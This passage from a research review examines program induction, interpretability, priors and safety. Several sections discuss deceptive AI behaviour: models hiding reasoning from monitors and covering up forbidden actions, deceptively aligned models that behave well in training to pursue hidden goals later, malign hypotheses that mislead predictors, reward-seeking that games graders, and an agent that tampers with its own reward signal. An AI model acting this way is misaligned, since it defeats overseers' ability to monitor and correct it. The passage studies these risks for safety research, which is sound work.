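A strict preference for short programs favors unreadable ones, which is a problem for program induction. Writing "temperature" instead of "t" adds ten characters, or about 70 bits, which divides a program's starting weight by 2^70, or about 10^21. Comments are worse, since they add length without affecting what the program does. Designers can avoid some of this by counting each name as one symbol, whatever its length. Compression can also create useful parts, as DreamCoder's search for shared functions shows. *Research Agenda* relies on the same effect.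 It proposes measuring length in a language people know, such as Python, so that the shortest way to define a strange new concept is to build it in simple steps from familiar ones. An opaque neural network would be a long definition, because every weight would count toward the length. *Research Agenda* still predicts a fair amount of annoying messiness, including "code golf", the game of writing programs in as few characters as possible.

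The last mathematical argument uses Manuel Blum's speedup theorem of 1967. Certain artificial problems have no fastest program, because any program that solves them can be replaced by another that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. In one commenter's sketch of how this can happen, the slow program has to simulate other programs to see whether they stop, while the faster one has some of the answers stored in a table that no general method could have produced. A reader would see a list of correct answers but couldn't tell why they are correct. Nobody has shown that intelligence is a problem of this kind, so the argument illustrates how speed can make a program harder to understand but gives little evidence about real systems.

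Wyeth concludes that starting with a short algorithm may gain nothing for safety once the algorithm has learned and rewritten itself. This goes a little far for program inductors, because their hypotheses stay in a fixed language unless someone allows that language to change. The conclusion applies much better to the hope for a single elegant algorithm of intelligence, which Wyeth set out to examine.

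### How well people read programs

Researchers have rarely tested whether people understand learned programs. Zahra Bashir, Michael Bowling and Levi Lelis said in 2023 that nobody had systematically evaluated the interpretability of programmatic policies (programs that choose an agent's actions), even though papers often promoted them as interpretable.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), in which Stephen Muggleton and colleagues tested logic programs on people. The participants could not work out the rule for a relationship from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly once they saw the definition that a program inductor had learned from examples.

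Muggleton's group also tested how well people understand programs that contain helper concepts invented by the learner. For example, a program for "grandparent" is shorter if it first defines "parent" as "mother or father", but the learner has no word for this concept and might call it p1. Such anonymous names affected how well people understood a program, and so did the program's complexity. Wentworth is right, then, that readers rely heavily on the labels.

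A learned program can even make people worse at a task. Lun Ai and colleagues (2021) taught people simple two-player games, with or without rules that a machine had learned. The rules improved people's play if they were short enough and saved enough mental effort. Otherwise, people who saw the rules played worse than those who learned without them.

For safety, the more important skill is noticing when a program is wrong. Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, gave 62 people formal rules for a player in a game of capture the flag on a grid. A rule might require the player to reach the flag within a certain time and always stay away from opponents. Participants judged whether the rules would keep the player safe and let it complete its task, and their average accuracy was 45%. They were much better at recognizing good rules than at catching bad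 ones, and people who knew formal methods tended to be overconfident.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found something similar with much simpler models. In experiments with 3,800 people, some participants saw a formula that predicted apartment prices from two or eight features, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a two-feature formula were best at anticipating its predictions. But people who saw the formula were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

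These studies used small programs and formulas, and most participants weren't professional inspectors. But experts miss things too. Heartbleed, a missing length check that let attackers read the memory of web servers, went unnoticed in OpenSSL for about two years, even though anyone could read the source code.

Language models might do much of the reading instead of people. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis measured legibility by having one language model describe a program in words and another rebuild it from the description. If the rebuilt program behaves like the original, the description must have captured what the program does. Programs they had deliberately obfuscated scored consistently lower. This method is cheaper than recruiting people, but it measures legibility to a language model, which may be able to follow code that no person can.

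### What reading can't settle

Someone who understands every line of a program still can't always tell what it will do. Consider a program whose every line a child can follow. It takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one, repeating this until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before stopping. The Collatz conjecture is that the program stops for every starting number. As of 2025, nobody had proved this, although computers had checked every starting number up to 2^71.

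The general limit is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, a perfect checker for whether a program ever outputs the word "launch" could be used to decide whether any program P stops. One could write a new program that runs P silently and then outputs "launch", so that it outputs the word if and only if P stops. Turing proved that no procedure can decide whether every program stops, so the checker can't exist.

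People can still analyze particular programs. Programmers often prove things about their own programs, usually because they wrote them with the proof in mind. An analysis tool can also leave some cases undecided. Linux uses such a tool to check small programs that users load into the core of the operating system. This verifier follows the paths each program might take, and rejects the program unless it can establish that the program will stop and use only memory it has permission to use. As a result, it also rejects some harmless programs.

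Restricted languages avoid part of the limit. If a language has no open-ended loops or recursion, a computer could in principle settle any question about what a program does on a finite set of inputs by trying them all. Most of the small languages for text editing and colored grids are like this. In practice, 100 yes-or-no inputs allow about 10^30 combinations, and no known method avoids this kind of growth in every case. A restricted language also can't express some programs, such as its own interpreter. If it could, one could write a program in the language that runs itself and returns a different answer from its own, which is impossible.

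Neural networks face much the same limits. A single pass through a network always stops, because it consists of a fixed number of multiplications, additions and simple operations like replacing negative numbers with zero. But Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as the combination problem just described. A language model that keeps reading its own output, with unlimited memory and time, is also subject to Turing's limit. The theory therefore gives explicit programs no automatic advantage. In practice, though, designers can pick a programming language in which the properties they care about are easy to check, and they have had much less success making such properties easy to check in large trained networks.

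### Algorithms inside small networks

Programs can be hard to read, and networks can be easier to understand than they look. One of the clearest examples is a network that learned to add modulo 113 by treating numbers as angles. Nanda and colleagues found this method by noticing patterns, rather than by reading weights one at a time. The numbers that represent the network's inputs rise and fall in regular waves, and the network uses only five of the 56 possible wave frequencies.

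For each frequency, the network combines the cosines and sines of the two inputs' angles, x and y, approximately according to the identity

cos(x + y) = cos(x) × cos(y) - sin(x) × sin(y)

and a matching one for the sine. This gives it the angle of the sum without ever adding the two numbers directly.

A description like this could fit by coincidence, so the researchers tested it by deleting parts of the computation. Removing the five frequencies destroyed the network's ability to answer correctly, while removing everything else slightly improved its predictions. The researchers also tracked the method during training and found that it had been developing gradually long before the sudden jump in accuracy, which came as the network lost the answers it had memorized.

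Still, "add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" is a far shorter description of what the network does, and any programmer would understand it at once. Skilled researchers had to work hard to recover a method more complicated than this obvious one. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could lead it to learn a different algorithm for the same task, or several imperfect ones that run side by side. Anyone who retrains a network may therefore have to start the analysis again.

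Large language models are much harder to understand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the approximate size of the answer, another computes the last digit, 5, and the two combine to give 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school. But tracing gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, notes that current ways of splitting networks into understandable parts lack solid theoretical foundations.

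### Networks made to be read

Another option is to train a network to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a person can follow.

One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. A tiny part of the network does this. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention step later copies the opening mark's type to the end of the text. On average, the parts responsible for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

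This comes close to a readable program, and gradient descent found it without anyone supplying a programming language. But sparse models take roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability. Larger models improved the trade-off between ability and ease of understanding, but Gao and colleagues hadn't managed to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than current language models have.

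In 2026 researchers began having a language model read, edit or write another network's weights directly. *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra wrote a network that plays Go, had it play practice games, and changed the weights after analyzing the games it lost.

Toumbourou then gave Claude Fable 5.2 the smaller job of setting all 5,994 weights of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Claude had to write code that produced the weights by formula, without fitting, regression or search. After each attempt, Claude saw the network's loss and accuracy on 10,000 training images and a table of which digits the network had mistaken for which others. After 50 attempts, the networks from three separate runs got 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% of the test images right.

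In the best run, the first attempt used detectors for lines at four angles, plus a hand-drawn template of each digit, and scored 71%. By step 18, a version with detectors for loops and corners scored 83%. The next big improvement came at step 31, when Claude rebuilt the final layer from measurements collected by running specially designed networks on the training images. This raised the score to 89%. Claude spent 22 of the 50 steps on such measurements.

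Unlike trained weights, these weights come with source code that states the purpose of each part. But the change at step 31 suggests a limit. A person can check the reason for a line detector by looking at it, whereas a weight that comes from measuring how often some feature appears in eights and in threes is closer to what gradient descent finds. Ordinary training reaches about the same accuracy after 50 steps and then does much better. Yann LeCun complained in 1998 that designing such features by hand was a daunting task that people had to repeat for every new problem. Language models greatly reduce the labor, but nobody has shown that they can write a large network this way.

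### From full explanations to monitoring

The teams with the most experience interpreting large networks have lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems where it could measure progress directly.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Its main goal had been to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking the network into parts and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now favors work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

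Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to the difficulty. Developers have largely monitored models by reading what they write, including their written reasoning, and this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and people investigating such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

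For that purpose, a rough translation may be more useful than a complete mechanism. Anthropic has trained Claude to turn its own internal activity into readable text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder converts data into another form and then tries to reconstruct the original from it. According to Lindsey, this kind of translation is proving tractable, and Anthropic now uses it in monitors for deployed models, though the monitors aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

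This favors explicit programs up to a point. An interpreter defines exactly what a line of Python means, while a translation of neural activity is produced by another network and may leave out or misstate something important. But such translations are available for the most capable systems that exist, and they cover what those systems are considering as well as what they predict. A Schema agent's readable model of a game does not reveal the agent's aims, so even its developers might want to use such translations to monitor it.

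### Extracting a program after training

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed combining the two approaches. A neural network would do the learning, because networks are good at it. Automated tools would then work out what the network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Other AI systems would search for a proof that the code meets a written specification. People would use the code and discard the network. They wouldn't have to trust the extraction process or the proof-finder, because a simple program can check the finished proof.

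The MIPS system, which Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues presented in *Opening the AI black box* (2024), carries out the extraction step for very small networks. It uses recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and store their memory as a list of numbers called the hidden state. MIPS first looks for the smallest such network that can learn a task. It then simplifies the network's weights and tries to express its hidden states as whole numbers or bits. If that works, the network can be written as a finite table that lists the next state and output for each state and input. Finally, it searches for a short formula that reproduces the table and writes the formula in Python.

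A network that adds two binary numbers from right to left, for example, has to store whether it is carrying a one, so its hidden states cluster around two values, which MIPS can treat as 0 and 1. Two input bits and the carry give the table eight rows. Two formulas cover all of them. The output is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed, and did this without having seen any human code. GPT-4, which wrote programs directly, solved 30. But the tasks were tiny, and MIPS depends on networks whose memory settles into a few distinct values, which a language model's memory of a conversation probably doesn't do.

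Other researchers have proved properties of the programs they extracted. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama (2018) trained networks to play games and then trained decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, to imitate them. The trees matched the networks at Pong and at balancing a pole on a cart, but did slightly worse at making a simulated animal run. For a toy version of Pong, the researchers proved that the extracted tree never loses. They could do this without understanding the network, because the proof was about the tree. But the tree received the ball's position and speed as numbers, so they didn't have to extract a program for vision.

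In a trivial sense, every network is already a program, made up of a few loops that multiply and add, and billions of constants. Extracting a program from a network is therefore worthwhile only if the result is much shorter or better organized, and a system that contains a great deal of knowledge may not have a short description. Developers must then either leave out whatever the extraction tools can't explain, which loses some of the network's abilities, or keep it as an opaque component.

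Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) studied tiny transformers that pick the largest number from a short list, and used their understanding of the networks to write compact proofs of how accurate they were. Better understanding allowed shorter proofs. But even in networks this small, the weights had small irregularities that followed no pattern the researchers could describe, and these added up and weakened what they could prove.

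Like Tegmark and Omohundro, *Research Agenda* separates how a system learns from what it produces. It argues that earlier symbolic systems failed because symbolic structures are hard to search through, and that a different kind of process could still output such a structure. In 2025 the proposal had well-developed theory for only one of its three subproblems and described another as having almost no prior work. For a controller with a few numerical inputs, developers can already train a network, extract a program from it and prove something useful about that program. Nobody has done the same for a system that holds a conversation or writes software.

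## What choosing the prior controls

The builders of a program inductor also influence what it learns, because they choose its programming language and its rule for weighing programs before learning begins. These choices determine which explanation the system ranks highest when several fit the data. If they gave the builders firm control over what the system learns, it would matter less that people struggle to read the results.

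### The same numbers in another language

In the earlier example, the learner had seen 2, 4, 8 and gave 16 an 88% probability of coming next, because doubling took 10 bits to write and the formula n² − n + 2 took 13. A designer could make doubling take 13 bits and the formula 10 by building in an operation for squares and making it more awkward to multiply the previous number.

| Rule | Length | Share after 2, 4, 8 | Next number |
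|---|---|---|---|
| n² − n + 2 | 10 bits | about 88% | 14 |
| Double the previous number | 13 bits | about 11% | 16 |
| Repeat the list 2, 4, 8 | 16 bits | about 1% | 2 |

The data are the same, but the favored prediction is now 14. So the designer controls the inductive bias, at least when there are only three hypotheses and anyone can check their predictions.

If doubling is the true rule, this mistake is small, about 3.2 bits as before. A language that favored the polynomial more strongly would make it larger. Suppose doubling took 1,000 more bits to write than the polynomial, and each exception took 20 bits. After seeing 16, the learner might choose "the polynomial, except that the fourth number is 16". If no other rule gave a shorter explanation, it could keep adding exceptions through about 50 wrong predictions before doubling became the shorter of the two.

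No language is neutral enough to avoid the problem. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that every learning algorithm needs assumptions that help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. Even Solomonoff's mixture, which includes every computable source of data, assumes the data come from a computable source.

### The invariance theorem

For general-purpose languages, a theorem limits how much the choice can matter. Write K_U(x) for the length of the shortest program that prints x in language U. For any two such languages U and V, there is a constant c with

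|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c, for every string x.

A program in either language can run in the other with an interpreter in front of it, so c is the length of the longer interpreter. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives LISP and Python as an example, and adds that c may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

A 10,000-bit interpreter, about 1,250 characters of text, adds a negligible loss when spread over a billion observations. But each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so the same interpreter can change a hypothesis's prior weight by a factor of up to 2^10,000. If a learner has only a few thousand bits of relevant data, its conclusions may therefore depend more on its programming language than on the data.

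The theorem is also less reassuring about systems that people can build. Solomonoff priors based on different languages come to agree as data accumulate, and they have computable approximations, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these two reassurances conflict because the approximations don't always converge. A builder who has to approximate a Solomonoff prior therefore can't assume that more data will cancel out the choice of language.

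The obvious remedy would be to find a language that is natural in some objective sense. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) ranks this as the field's most important open problem and probably its hardest. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an attempt by Markus Müller to find stable weights for languages based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such weights exist. Requiring the language to have a short interpreter in some reference language doesn't solve the problem either, because someone still has to choose the reference language.

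### A prior that keeps an agent from learning

Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", which can make AIXI follow an arbitrary routine forever, is surprisingly easy to construct.

Pick any routine that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing. Then take an ordinary universal mixture over environments and build a trap from it. The trap behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the routine, but from the agent's first departure onward it pays a reward of zero forever. Leike and Hutter combine the two:

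new mixture = 1/2 × trap + ε/2 × ordinary mixture,

where ε is a small number of one's choosing. (The weights may add up to less than 1.) While the agent sticks to the routine, the trap and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so nothing it observes can change their relative weights.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.01, and doing nothing earns 0.05 on average. The agent is 99% sure that it is in the trap, so it expects at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01, from trying anything else, even if the ordinary mixture predicts the maximum reward. It therefore does nothing, although another action might have earned 1 every time. It will leave this routine only if it expects the routine to earn almost nothing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares the routine to a dogmatic ideology that people follow because they fear hell.

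This prior is still universal because it gives some weight to every computable environment. It also doesn't require a strange language. With ε at 0.01, a program for the ordinary language needs only about seven extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. An interpreter for the other direction has to include descriptions of the ordinary language, the routine and ε, but it needn't be long either. A change of language that would cause a predictor to make only a few more errors can therefore stop an agent from ever learning to act well.

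In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the routine gets every third bit right. The dogmatic agent also gets a third of them right, which is worse than guessing at random. They also show that any computable routine, including doing nothing, is almost perfectly intelligent under some universal prior, if intelligence means expected reward averaged over all environments. The problem also affects agents other than AIXI that plan by averaging over environments, unless no mistake in those environments is permanent and the agent is patient enough to explore them.

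Exploration can help such an agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. The agent above would draw from the ordinary mixture about 1% of the time and soon find out nothing terrible happens. In *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a forum discussion of the result, one commenter suggests a training phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and forces it to try various actions. Both remedies make the agent do things that are disastrous according to its prior, and sometimes the prior will be right. Leike and Hutter note that one exploring agent with a guarantee must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

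A builder could use a dogmatic prior to keep an agent inside an approved routine, as long as the routine's reward stayed above ε. But the builder would first need a program for the approved behavior, and could run that program directly instead.

### Reasoners inside short programs

The dogmatic prior is sabotaged on purpose, but in 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior has a flaw nobody intended. Some short programs describe entire worlds, some of those worlds contain intelligent beings, and the beings might shape their program's output to influence whoever relies on the prior. Christiano called such a prior "malign". His argument can be checked premise by premise, though it sounds like science fiction. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops it and collects objections.

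Solomonoff's prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, and a very short program can simulate a universe for billions of years. Xu gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, whose rules take about four bytes in the most favorable language. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would take another eight bytes and a method for reading out bits another two, and allows 10 to 1,000 bytes for such a world in general. Nobody has seen intelligence arise in the Game of Life, so the eight bytes are a hunch. Still, the laws of our own universe look fairly short, and it did produce intelligent life. If a prior includes all programs, it is hard to reject the argument's premise that some short ones simulate worlds with intelligent life.

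The beings also need a reason to interfere. They might work out the laws of their world, notice how short those laws are, and realize that people elsewhere could be running their world as a hypothesis. They could then predict those people's data accurately until their program had gained weight, and give a false prediction when an important decision depended on it. Xu convincingly answers the objection that a program that predicts correctly and later switches must be longer than one that just predicts correctly. The program contains only the laws of a world, and the beings in it decide to switch.

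Many such civilizations might cancel one another out, since they would want different things. Xu answers that one simple world may dominate, or that the civilizations could take turns or strike bargains. That seems possible, but it adds more speculation.

It is less clear that the beings could control the output. One critic of Christiano pointed out that a program's rule for writing output can be independent of the rules that run the world inside it, so the beings cannot observe which of their actions would write a 0 or a 1. In the critic's example, a small machine has 80 instructions, each of which can write a 0, a 1 or nothing. That makes 3^80 possible output rules, and guessing the right one could take about 127 bits. Christiano replied that the beings could prepare signals for many possible rules at once. He added that the explanation we want has a similar difficulty, because hardly any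 output rules record what one particular camera sees.

The outcome depends on how the beings' program compares with that intended explanation. To predict a camera's images, the intended program might simulate our universe, but it must also specify where the camera is and how its pixels become bits, which could take a long description. The beings' program doesn't need to include any of this, since they can work out for themselves what data people are likely to be predicting. They can also focus on cases where their influence would matter. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring all other cases would multiply their weight by 10^9 to 10^12, equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

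If the critic's figure of 127 bits were correct, it would more than cancel this gain. But nobody knows the corresponding figures for the honest program, and nobody can calculate the posterior weights, since the prior is uncomputable. There are therefore arguments for and against the premise that malign programs outweigh honest ones, but no measurements.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the beings live in a computable world, so they can't simulate anyone who uses an uncomputable prior. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but any practical method has to favor fast programs, and a program that runs a universe before it prints anything is extremely slow. The beings therefore couldn't simulate the users of any prior they could influence. One reply is that they don't need to, just as an expert on a government panel can guess what makes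 officials trust one adviser over another without simulating the government. That would save the argument only if such guesses were good enough to beat honest predictors, which the reply doesn't show.

If malign programs did have substantial weight, Solomonoff's guarantee would be little help, because it limits the learner's total loss and counts every prediction equally. A program that predicts a million bits correctly and then misleads users with one false prediction will lose its weight, but only after they have acted on that prediction.

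Some researchers think the argument applies to capable predictors in general. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* imagines an honest AI oracle that has to predict whether the president will later be satisfied with a war or a concession. The oracle reasons that such a moment may be simulated far more often than it really happens, concludes that it is probably in a simulation, and predicts whatever it thinks the simulators would arrange. The post concedes that the argument is unlikely to have practical consequences soon.

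Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI safety, reaches a similar conclusion in a review of Xu's post. She thinks the problem requires an agent that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses about its own observations rather than about the whole world, and can reason about which civilizations might be simulating it. She expects the problem to affect speed priors and neural networks too. Another commenter suggested that an AI could halt and ask for help whenever a plan seemed good in some ways and terrible in others. Kosoy answered that an AI that paused at every small conflict would never act, and that if it tolerated some conflict, the malign hypothesis would win because it would look astronomically more likely than the true one.

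### What smaller languages and time limits exclude

Most working program inductors are safe from simulated civilizations because their hypotheses are too restricted to contain one. The same restrictions limit what the inductors can learn.

| Restriction | Could a hypothesis contain reasoners? | What the learner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Context trees of fixed depth | No | Any pattern that needs a longer memory, such as counting |
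| Short programs in a small language for text or grids | No | Whatever the operations can't express |
| A billion steps per program | Not ones that take long to evolve | Every explanation that needs more computation |
| Prior weight divided by running time | Yes, with less weight | Some preference for short but slow explanations |

The prior in the last row gives less protection than one might expect, even if it looks like the best choice. Suppose a world needs 10^60 steps before anyone in it can interfere. Dividing its weight by 10^60 has the same effect as adding about 200 bits, or 25 bytes, to its program, which is small compared with Xu's range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for the program itself. Physical limits on computation give much more protection. A search that runs programs in phases, as Levin search does, can't run any program for 10^60 steps before phase 200. At a billion billion steps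 per second, it would be in about phase 84 after a year. In practice, anyone who approximates a speed prior also imposes a hard time limit, and that limit provides the protection.

Restrictions on a language are also easy to bypass. Xu invents a version of Python in which programmers must type every character ten times. For most tasks, the shortest program in this language uses a built-in command that runs ordinary Python code from quoted text. If the new language had some safety property that Python lacked, most of these programs would bypass it. A designer who wants a restriction to hold has to make sure that the permitted parts can't be combined, by a person or by the search, into an interpreter for a less restricted language.

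Restricting the language enough to make it safe would barely reduce a system's ability to edit text in a spreadsheet, but it could remove most of its ability to predict people. To predict how a negotiator will respond, a system needs hypotheses that do some of the negotiator's reasoning, and people sometimes reason about how to mislead whoever is watching. Nobody has shown where a language becomes dangerous between one that can express a formula for extracting initials and one that can express a simulated civilization.

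The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asks for a prior in this middle ground in its research agenda *Learning Theory*. The prior should be computable, favor simple hypotheses, and make it possible to calculate the best plan and the cost of learning in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the description. That would allow safety proofs about systems that can run on real hardware instead of about Solomonoff's ideal. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this question.

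### Simplicity, speed and deceptive models

A hypothesis can be dangerous even if it doesn't contain another universe. AI safety researchers worry about deceptive models, which have their own goal and behave well during training only because they have worked out that this will let them pursue it later. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger asks whether a learner biased toward simple or fast models would be likely to learn a deceptive one.

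Hubinger suspects that a preference for simplicity would favor deception. An honest model has to contain a description of what people want, or a reliable way of finding it and a reason to care about it. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including whichever is easiest to describe, and will figure out what people want as a means to that goal. A preference for speed would favor honesty, because a deceptive model spends time working out how to behave well when an honest one would simply do so.

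Under the kind of speed prior described earlier, the preference for short programs is much stronger than the preference for fast ones. As a made-up example, suppose the honest model's goal takes 300 bits to describe, the deceptive model's takes 50, and the rest of their descriptions are equally long. The deceptive model then starts with 2^250 times the weight of the honest one. If weight falls in proportion to running time, the deceptive model would have to run 2^250 times as long as the honest one to cancel that advantage.

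A harsher penalty would reverse the result. At one bit per 1,000 steps, 250,000 extra steps would cancel the deceptive model's advantage. But the same penalty would apply to any model that takes many steps on a hard problem, which is how today's strongest systems do much of their best work. These bit counts are also invented. Nobody has measured how long either kind of goal is inside a capable system, so we have only intuition about which kind the simplicity bias favors.

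A prior that favors fast programs may not even rule out slow parts within them. Xu illustrates Hubinger's argument with a program that classifies images by first searching for a neural network and then running it. Finding the fastest network could take so long that the whole program would finish sooner with a slower one. The fastest program overall might therefore contain a network that does more computation than classifying images requires, and some of the extra computation could serve another goal.

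### How developers shape a network's bias

Developers of neural networks never write down a prior, but they influence it by choosing the training data and its order, the architecture, and the settings of gradient descent. AISI's agenda also lists less obvious influences, such as tokenization (how a system splits text into pieces).

Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis (2019) measured the resulting bias directly in small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, and so 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. When they chose the weights at random, some simple functions came up repeatedly, while complicated ones were rarer by many orders of magnitude. If every function were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice.

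In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues estimated the prior of similar small networks from random weights. They combined it with how well each function fits the training data and accurately predicted which functions gradient descent would find. They could also weaken the bias toward simple functions by changing how widely the starting weights were spread. This comes close to choosing a prior for a network and checking that it works. But it was possible only because the networks were tiny, and a language model has far too many possible functions for anyone to estimate their probabilities this way.

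For larger networks, developers can test the bias by observing behavior. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) showed image classifiers pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When a standard network gave either the shape's label or the texture's, it chose the shape only 22% of the time. People nearly always chose the shape. The researchers then trained the same architecture on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless for identifying the object, and the figure rose to 81%. Changing the data changed the bias substantially, and the researchers didn't have to specify what a shape is.

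Such changes can also have unintended effects. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to programming. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. When the requests in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class, the resulting model almost never gave such answers, even though the code was the same. The researchers controlled all the data and could read it, but they had not predicted its effect.

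The pattern also appears in AISI's agenda, which is mostly a list of questions. These include which architectures and training methods push a network toward helpful or deceptive behavior, why identical setups sometimes produce networks that work quite differently inside, and whether developers could detect these differences early enough to intervene. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes Christiano's related concern that following an undesirable policy may be a simpler way for a network to generalize than predicting accurately.

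Christiano's *Learning the Prior* (2020) proposes a way to give a network a prior that people have chosen. An optimizer searches for a long text of background beliefs that people find plausible in advance and that helps them predict the known data. A network then learns to predict what people would conclude about new cases if they had that text. People's judgment would replace the network's own bias in choosing between explanations. But the text might have to be far longer than anyone could read, so people would need AI systems to help them judge it.

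Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, may add a bias that developers don't intend. More varied training with the same total computation could favor strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

Developers usually vary training environments to keep a model from learning narrow tricks, but this may encourage something worse, a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts spread evenly across environments. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them has about 1,000 chances to earn a reward and grow stronger. With 1,000 environments, it has ten. The general habit has 10,000 chances in both cases. This count isn't conclusive, because it leaves out how likely a model is to find either strategy in the first place.

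### What a written prior doesn't tell its author

An explicit language lets builders exclude hypotheses with a certainty that training data cannot give them. For example, leaving out open-ended loops and recursion rules out every program that never stops. No developer can prove a comparable fact about everything a large network might learn from its training.

Predicting which of the remaining hypotheses will become most probable is much harder. With three rules for 2, 4, 8, a builder can list them. With more, a builder can draw programs at random from the prior and observe what they do, similar to what Valle-Pérez and colleagues did with random weights. But a sample mostly shows hypotheses that are probable under the prior, and the data can make an improbable one the most probable.

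Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 2^(-40), or about one in a trillion. A million random draws from the prior will almost certainly miss it. Suppose also that this hypothesis gives the observed data a probability of 2^(-50), while the rest of the prior gives them a combined probability of 2^(-100). Multiplying prior by fit gives 2^(-90) for the rare hypothesis and about 2^(-100) for all the others together, so the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in its favor. Fifty bits of better fit is less than the information in eight characters of plain text. A learner with a large data set and a rich language may therefore settle on an explanation that its builders assigned an exact weight but never saw when they tested the prior.

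## From a transparent predictor to a safe agent

Suppose builders learned a world model that was accurate, written in code and easy to read. To turn it into an agent, they would have to add a planner that chooses actions by their predicted results. The agent could then do serious harm even if the model contained no mistakes, because an accurate model would also predict what the agent would gain by deceiving people or stopping them from switching it off.

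### Taking over the reward

The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen and AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, illustrate the problem with a thought experiment in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Everything that has happened so far fits both the hypothesis that the reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number that reaches the camera. The agent can test which is true by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

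This test is well worth trying for an agent that plans far ahead. Suppose ordinary work yields a reward of 0.7 per step, running the test forfeits one step's reward, and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 1% chance of being true, in which case it would gain an extra 0.3 per step. If the agent plans a million steps ahead, its expected gain is 0.01 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 3,000. If it plans only 100 steps ahead, its expected gain is 0.3, which is less than the reward forfeited.

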